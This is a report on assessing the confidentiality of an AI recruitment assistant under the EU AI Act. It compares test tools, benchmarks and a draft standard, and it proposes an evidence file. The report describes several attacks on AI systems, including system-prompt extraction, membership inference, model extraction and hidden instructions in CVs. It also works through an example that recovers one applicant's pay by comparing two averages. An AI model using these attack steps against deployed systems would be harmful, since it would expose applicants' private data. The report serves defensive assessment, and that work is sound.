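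When the hiring company runs Promptfoo on its own assistant, it is still doing a first-party assessment. But OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, so if the assistant uses an OpenAI model, the model's supplier also owns the test, and if it uses a competitor's model, OpenAI has a commercial interest in a bad result.

The open code is a safeguard because competitors and researchers can check it for tests that favour one company. But in the free edition, several tests, including the one for extracting stored documents, rely on a remote service to write the attacks, and outsiders can't inspect that service as they can the code. OpenAI could also learn a lot about the attacks that customers' products will face, which would make it easier to train a model on close variants of them.

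This is a reason to run a second tool from a different owner on the same assistant, and to plant one or two faults to see whether each tool finds them. It does not show that anyone has softened a test. OpenAI takes more care when it brings in outside assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes work by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce under a protocol that includes disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. When it announced its purchase of Promptfoo, OpenAI promised to continue the open-source project but did not promise to keep test design separate from its model business.

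Owners can also withdraw a tool. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled its hosted testing service, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026 and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. Gonzales warns that a test that never ran may be harder to notice than a failed one if the company's release software still shows a green light. The hiring company has to keep its technical documentation for ten years, so it should store the prompts, answers and scoring rules itself.

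### Gaps against the draft European standard

The definition of a confidentiality attack in the draft standard prEN 18282 provides a more demanding checklist than the presets. The table compares it with Promptfoo's full catalogue. The last row covers data that the system handles in use, which the definition may include because it introduces its examples with "for instance".

| Part of the definition | Tests in the catalogue | What a provider would have to add |
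|---|---|---|
| Extracting training data | One, which uses repetitive prompts to make a model print training text | Canaries planted before fine-tuning |
| Membership inference | None | A canary audit, or comparison with models trained without the record |
| Model inversion | None | A test that tries to reconstruct records or what the model learned about a group |
| Model extraction | None | An attempt to train a copy on the answers, and a review of query limits |
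| System prompts and embedded instructions | Prompt extraction, and related tests that ask about the system's tools and the underlying model | A judge that recognises paraphrases |
| Other proprietary behaviour, such as ranking criteria | None specific, but users can write their own | A description of what counts as revealing the criteria |
| Personal data in use | Direct requests, social engineering, other users' sessions, stored documents and access rules | The employer's access rules and an inspection of the code |

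The coverage of Promptfoo's ready-made tests reflects what a prompt-based tool can do. Anyone can ask a finished assistant for its system prompt, but membership inference needs planted records, other models for comparison, or at least the probabilities behind an answer, and model extraction may need a hundred thousand queries. Passing the ready-made tests is therefore no evidence that a system resists membership inference, model extraction or model inversion.

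For the applicants' files, the catalogue is much stronger than the draft's definition. The drafters focused on attacks specific to AI, while Promptfoo's customers also worry about ordinary access-control failures. CEN-CENELEC's draft does define "exposure-restricted data", data that would pose an unacceptable risk if unauthorised parties saw it. That term clearly fits applicants' medical notes, and a provider could use it to decide which files its tests must protect.

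### What popular benchmarks measure

A developer might instead point to the scores that AI companies already publish. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which leading developers commonly report. It used a language model to match the questions to the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists as relevant to systemic risk. The model's decisions agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

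On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. These shares overlap because one question can count towards several categories. The average weights each benchmark equally, so one with 790 questions counts as much as one with 115,700. The hallucination figure is also on the high side, because most of those questions come from a general-knowledge exam where the researchers counted a wrong answer as a hallucination.

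None of the study's 22 categories covers disclosure, so the share of questions that test it is unknown rather than zero. The closest-sounding category, offensive cyber capabilities, has 31 questions, but it concerns attacks that a model could help with, not attacks on the model. The six benchmarks test things like factual knowledge, reasoning and social bias, so their scores are still almost useless as evidence that a model protects confidential information. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are insufficient for the risk assessment that the law requires.

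Benchmarks designed for confidentiality could avoid this gap but have the same defects as other benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre sorted the criticisms in about 110 studies into nine groups. One of the most important is that a benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. For example, a program that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%.

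A confidentiality suite can have the same flaw. If every attack in it sounds hostile and every legitimate question is polite, an assistant can get a perfect score by refusing rude messages. The suite needs polite attacks and curt legitimate requests, and the vendor should show that it has both.

Poor documentation is another of the nine problems. The review cites an analysis of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks. Only four came with scripts for reproducing the results, and no more than ten repeated the evaluation or reported statistical significance. A provider would have trouble justifying a score from most of these benchmarks to an authority three years later.

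The review can't show how common such faults are in general, because Eriksson and colleagues started from one critical paper, followed the citations, and kept only works that were mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. Their list is best used as questions to ask a vendor before buying.

### The case for fixed suites

The first advantage of fixed suites is their low cost. If each attempt costs two cents, including the automated judge, a suite of 500 attacks costs €10 to run. The hiring company could run it after each of its 50 small changes a year for €500, a third of what the specialist charges for one day. Eriksson and colleagues note that developers value benchmarks as a cheap signal they can obtain regularly during development.

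Frequent runs are very good at catching regressions. Suppose an engineer's change lets one old attack through half the time. If the company sends each attack five times, it has a 97% chance of seeing that attack succeed at least once (1 − 0.5^5). A human tester would be slower, and by the tenth update would probably skip some of the old attacks out of boredom.

A shared suite also lets buyers compare products. If two recruitment tools face the same 500 attacks and one discloses confidential information in 5 cases and the other in 40, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result helps an employer compare the tools' resistance to known attacks, although the better tool may still disclose information to an attacker who adapts. COMPL-AI ran models from several large companies through the same tests and found that most did well on harmful content, but many scored only about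 50% on cybersecurity and fairness. Companies that choose their own tests have little reason to publish low scores like these.

The best argument for a compulsory set of known attacks is that some providers would otherwise test nothing. Recruitment tools go on sale without any outside check, and a small company may never have heard of membership inference. The tests would at least expose an assistant that recites its system prompt on request. At €10 a run, a regulator could also test 200 recruitment tools for €2,000, then send its few specialists to the ones that did worst. The suite doesn't need to represent all attacks for this purpose, because a tool that fails crude attacks is inadequate however it does on others.

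Providers may treat a compulsory suite as all they need to do rather than as a minimum. One who had planned to hire a specialist may decide that the suite is enough, and a customer may read "passed" as "secure". The authority could reduce this risk by calling the result a screening for known attacks, printing the date on it and attaching no presumption of conformity. Under those conditions, a compulsory suite would probably do more good than harm among providers who assess themselves, since many of them have little to lose from it.

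### From a legal requirement to evidence

Two recent proposals help decide what else belongs in the file. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the Act's obligations under eleven headings, divides each into smaller requirements, and assigns checks to them. It classifies every check by type, as either a control (such as a documented procedure or a safeguard) or a test of how the system behaves, and by target, which is the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

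Controls and tests have been described as "complementary rather than hierarchical". A control makes someone accountable and leaves a record, while a test shows what actually happens. Classifying each piece of evidence as a control or a test, and by what it covers, makes gaps easy to see. If the hiring company's file contained only the results of a test suite, it would have tests of the final product but nothing on the data, the model's training or the company's processes.

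The mapping is too coarse to use alone. For resistance to attacks under Article 15, the only method it lists is examining whether the provider carries out adversarial testing. An assessor could count that as satisfied after seeing any red-team report, including one by a weak team that found nothing. Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as a reusable reference that is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and illustrate it with a system from the car industry.

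Owotogbe and colleagues supply the missing precision by having an assessor start from an explicit claim that names the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the criterion for success. They also insist that evidence from one kind of condition doesn't carry over to others, so resistance to direct requests is little evidence that a system will resist instructions hidden in a CV. Practitioners rated the requirements, and 81% of the ratings were favourable, but this doesn't show that audits based on the requirements catch more faults.

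Until harmonised standards exist, national guidance can provide some detail. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding cybersecurity guideline that refers providers to existing standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security management. These standards are relevant to the parts of the assistant that are ordinary software, which the draft AI standard leaves to conventional cybersecurity.

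### Claims for the job-applicant assistant

The hiring company could begin with one claim for each of its four secrets.

| Secret | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' data | A recruiter with an ordinary account can't obtain information about an individual applicant for someone else's vacancy | Access limits, checked in the code and then attacked |
| Fine-tuning records | A user with 10,000 queries can't recover a past applicant's identity or medical notes | Removal of those details before training, and a canary audit |
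| System prompt | The prompt contains no personal data or passwords, so its disclosure would cause little harm | Reading the prompt |
| Model parameters | Only named staff and the hosting company can copy the parameters, and query limits make imitation expensive | Access records, the hosting contract and a trial of the limits |

The claim about the system prompt is deliberately modest because prompts are hard to keep secret, and the company can avoid much of the problem by moving the ranking formula into ordinary code that the model cannot access. Changing the design so there is less to protect is often easier than proving that a defence works.

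The file then needs several kinds of evidence, because each leaves something open.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Which files the model can receive, and by which routes | Whether the version on sale matches the design |
| Fixed suite | Known attacks fail on this version | New attacks, and routes the suite doesn't use |
| Canary audit | How much the model has memorised from fine-tuning | Current applicants' files and the system prompt |
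| Ten-day adaptive test | What a tester with stated skill, access and time could obtain | Stronger or more patient attackers |
| Monitoring and a drill | Whether staff notice an attack and stop it | Attacks that look like normal use |
| Statement of remaining risk | A decision about whether the risk is acceptable | Everything, if the other evidence is missing |

### How the evidence fits together

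Suppose the assistant blocks all 500 attacks in the fixed suite. The design reviewer then reads a diagram, asks one question and finds that the code doesn't check permissions on one of the three routes by which recruiters' questions can reach applicants' files. The code checks them for the search function and the daily summary email, but not for a store of earlier answers that saves computing time. The suite missed this because it started every test with the store empty.

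The engineers add the missing check, and the design documents no longer show a flaw. But when the company reruns the suite, this time with stored answers in place, eleven attacks succeed because someone forgot to switch on the new check in the customer version. The design review couldn't have caught this, so the file needs evidence both that the design is correct and that the product works.

Next, the specialist spends ten days attacking the assistant through a recruiter's account. She can't open any file for another vacancy, but she notices that the assistant will give average past pay for any group of applicants. She asks for the average of all 20 applicants for a colleague's vacancy and gets €41,000. Then she asks for the average without Ben and gets €40,500. Ben's past pay is

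20 × €41,000 − 19 × €40,500 = €50,500

Neither answer reveals anyone's pay by itself, so a judge that scores answers one at a time would pass both. The access code also worked as designed, because the designers had allowed statistics. Requiring every group to have at least ten members wouldn't help, since both groups are larger. The company could instead offer only a fixed set of averages, or add random noise to the averages it gives out. The specialist's two questions can then go into the fixed suite, with a rule that scores the two answers together.

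The company learns little from the adaptive test about the fine-tuning records, which the specialist has never seen and might not recognise. Before training, the company removed names, contact details and medical notes from these records and planted 100 invented ones, called canaries. If none of the canaries comes out in the audit, and they behave independently, the 95% upper bound on the share that this method could extract is about 3%. If the records of the 5,000 past applicants were as exposed as the canaries, up to about 150 of them could still be extractable. Removing the names and notes makes this tolerable, and the audit is mainly a check on whether anything went wrong.

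The drill covers attacks that succeed despite the other safeguards. The specialist starts downloading files that her account is allowed to see, at a rate no recruiter would need. If the alarm goes off and staff suspend the account within an hour, the company has evidence that it can detect and respond to such an attack. With a daily limit of 200 files per account, an attack that nobody notices for three days exposes at most 600 files through one account.

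The design review might take three days, the canary audit two, the adaptive test ten and the drill one. At €1,500 a day, the 16 days would cost €24,000, plus a negligible amount for the suite. A provider whose tool processes only anonymous test scores could reasonably do far less, since most of the claims wouldn't apply to it.

### Stating the remaining risk

The provider has to finish with a written statement of what it still doesn't know. The draft standard has a heading on risk acceptance and separate headings for documenting vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and testing, so this kind of record should fit the final version if the structure survives. For the assistant, the statement might read:

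"Starting on 3 March, one specialist with a recruiter's account spent ten days attacking version 4.2. She obtained one applicant's past pay by comparing averages. We removed that function, and she could not repeat the attack in two further days. She made about 20,000 queries. She did not test stolen administrator accounts or attacks by several recruiters working together. We found no way to extract the fine-tuning records but cannot exclude one."

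Someone who did not build the assistant should review the file claim by claim. The reviewer shouldn't combine the results into a single score, because a perfect suite result would hide a missing permission check. If the claim about applicants' data fails, the assistant isn't ready for sale, even if it protects its system prompt well.

A longer file can also create false confidence, because six weak pieces of evidence may look impressive together. The risk is greater if the same engineer produced all of them and made the same mistaken assumption each time. In the example, the suite and the access tests both assumed that a secret would appear in a single answer. For each claim, the reviewer should therefore look for the assumption that would invalidate several pieces of evidence if it were false, and spend any remaining money on testing it.
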